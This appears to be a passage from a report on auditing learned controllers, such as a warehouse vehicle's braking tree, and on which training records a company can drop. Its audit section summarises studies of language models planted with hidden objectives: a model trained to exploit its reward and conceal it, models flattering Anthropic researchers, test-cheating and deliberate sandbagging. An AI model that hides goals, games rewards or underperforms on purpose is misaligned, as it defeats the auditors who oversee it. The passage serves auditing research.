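A program can find the gap by counting. Twenty yes-or-no readings make 190 pairs with four combinations each, so the program can list which of the 760 combinations never occurred in the training log. Some will be physically impossible, but "outline, no vest" will be on the list. To find the visitor in a dim aisle, the program would have to check readings three at a time, which gives 9,120 combinations. A solver can then compute what the tree does for each missing combination. The log is therefore more useful to a company with readable rules than to one with only a network, because the rules let the company work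 out what the vehicle will do in situations missing from training.

The log won't help if it records only camera images. The fact that everyone wore a vest is then found in the simulator's settings or in the file that defines its human figures.

The reward can also suggest tests. Suppose it subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 100 for hitting somebody. A policy that maximises this reward will take up to a 1% risk of hitting somebody to save one second. A threshold in the tree might reflect that trade-off without showing the reason for it. An engineer who has read the reward would know to test situations where a small risk saves time.

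In an experiment with a simulated car, a training log helped explain one of the car's decisions. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained the car with a policy that consists entirely of a table of values for each combination of situation and action. Anyone can use the table to look up what the car will do, but not why. In one situation, the car steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. The researchers had logged every update, so they could rebuild the table with selected events left out. The decision reversed when they removed a single event from episode 435, in which the car had driven straight on and left the road.

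They repeated this for 47 decisions. Each came shortly before a failure by a version of the car trained without its bad experiences, or without the penalties for them. In 46 cases, removing a small group of events or their penalties made the original car choose the same action as the version that failed. For 25 of the 47 decisions, a single event was enough. If the warehouse company had a similar log and found that every event behind its braking rule involved a vest, it would know to test the rule when no vest is present.

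Rebuilding is exact for a table, but for networks researchers have to estimate which training events mattered, and the estimates can be poor. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour in a language model, then tried to trace it to the training runs that had taught it. Ranking training steps by the size of the update alone did more than four times better than chance, and matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour in two of three repetitions. The warehouse company shouldn't rely heavily on this kind of tracing, and it doesn't need it to count people without vests.

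Some records are necessary just to read the rules. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) audits networks that stand in for slow power-grid calculations. Besides the trained weights, the audit needed the exact preprocessing, the order of the input columns and the statistics used to scale them. Reading a tree requires the same records. If the tree tests whether reading 7 exceeds 0.6, nobody can tell that reading 7 is the vest without the column order.

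### Audits with different kinds of access

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a goal planted in a language model. The researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting its reward, then trained it further to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send messages and read replies.

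This is some of the best evidence that auditors need more than behaviour. But the comparison doesn't separate access to weights from access to training data, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed. Only one team was limited to messages, so the difference could also partly reflect the teams' skill.

Later audits mostly compare kinds of access to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate each model. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped the agent find the behaviour in some models but made it less successful in others.

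In one case, some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and the internal tools didn't help. It succeeded in 29 of 32 runs when it had the model write the user's next message, a technique from Marks and colleagues' experiment. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had been common in the training data. The technique thus recovered part of the training data from the model, which showed the agent what to test.

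Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. In another case, an internal tool found signs of programming-contest problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and the size of its own network. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals when estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but access to internals helped most when detecting lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a lie-detecting auditor with 100 replies and one internal layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 replies and no internals scored 0.90. But even with full access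 and the most data, scores fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the auditor had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues leave access to training data for future work.

Other audits also had mixed results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted biases in clinical models. All three internal tools helped it find biases about race, but one made it worse at finding biases about age. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperform. The team classified one of five models correctly when it could only examine them, and two of five when it could also train them.

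Much of this doesn't carry over to a small controller. Marks and colleagues' model had learned to conceal its objective, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward a braking network for concealing anything. An auditor who has the tree is also much better off than the team that could only send messages, because a solver can check the tree on every reading, while nobody can check a language model on every possible message. The difficulty of thinking of the right hypothesis probably does carry over. A control log is also harder to search than text, because it contains columns of numbers and an auditor has to count combinations instead of reading examples.

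### Four cases

How much training evidence a company can drop depends on which premises are true of its product.

| Case | Can drop | Must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Closed domain, complete specification | Reward, training data, network, fidelity score | Evidence for the specification, the inputs and the code |
| Partial specification | Fidelity score, the network's weights | Reward, data log and simulator settings |
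| Repeated extraction | Records of versions no longer in use | The above for every new version, plus a comparison with the last |
| Network kept running | Nothing, on the strength of the rules | All evidence about the network and its training |

Suppose a learned rule set decides whether a loading-dock door may open, using 12 yes-or-no sensors. There are 4,096 possible inputs, and the dock manager can write down the right answer for each. If software confirms that the rules give all 4,096 answers, it doesn't matter how the rules were produced. The company still has to show that the sensors work and that they don't miss anything relevant, such as somebody standing behind the door. But people who can list every right answer have little need for learning. Learning is more useful when a requirement is easy to state but hard to meet. For Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, the whole specification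 was "never lose", and training produced a way to meet it.

The warehouse vehicle has a partial specification. Its engineers can prove that the tree brakes for every outline, so they don't need to examine the training to check that property. They can't ignore the training for behaviour that no requirement covers, because the reward and the data log help them find missing requirements. Once they have added "brake for people without vests" and the solver has proved that the tree does this, they no longer need the records for that property either. They don't need the network's weights or the fidelity score, because the tree has replaced the network and they can examine the tree directly.

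If the company retrains the network and extracts a new tree every month, it has to check each one. When the record never includes a visitor, whether a tree brakes for outlines or for vests may be a coin toss, in which case the chance that six in a row all brake for outlines is 1 in 64. The company can rerun the proof each month if its specification is complete, but otherwise it has to know what the training rewards and what the new data contain, since those determine how the policy will change. Using a solver to compare each tree with the last one can reduce the work, because it will reveal a switch from outlines to vests even if nobody has written a requirement about vests.

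If the network keeps running and the tree is only used to explain it, the first premise is false, and a proof about the tree can't replace any evidence about the network. The engineers can test the network on made-up inputs, so they don't have to infer everything from its past behaviour. But they have to choose those inputs, and the training log is the best guide to which ones the network has never received.

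There are two partial exceptions. If the tree matches the network exactly on every permitted input, the company can treat the network as if the tree were in control, apart from rounding differences. If the network runs with a shield like Zhu and colleagues', the company can drop the training evidence only for the properties the shield guarantees.
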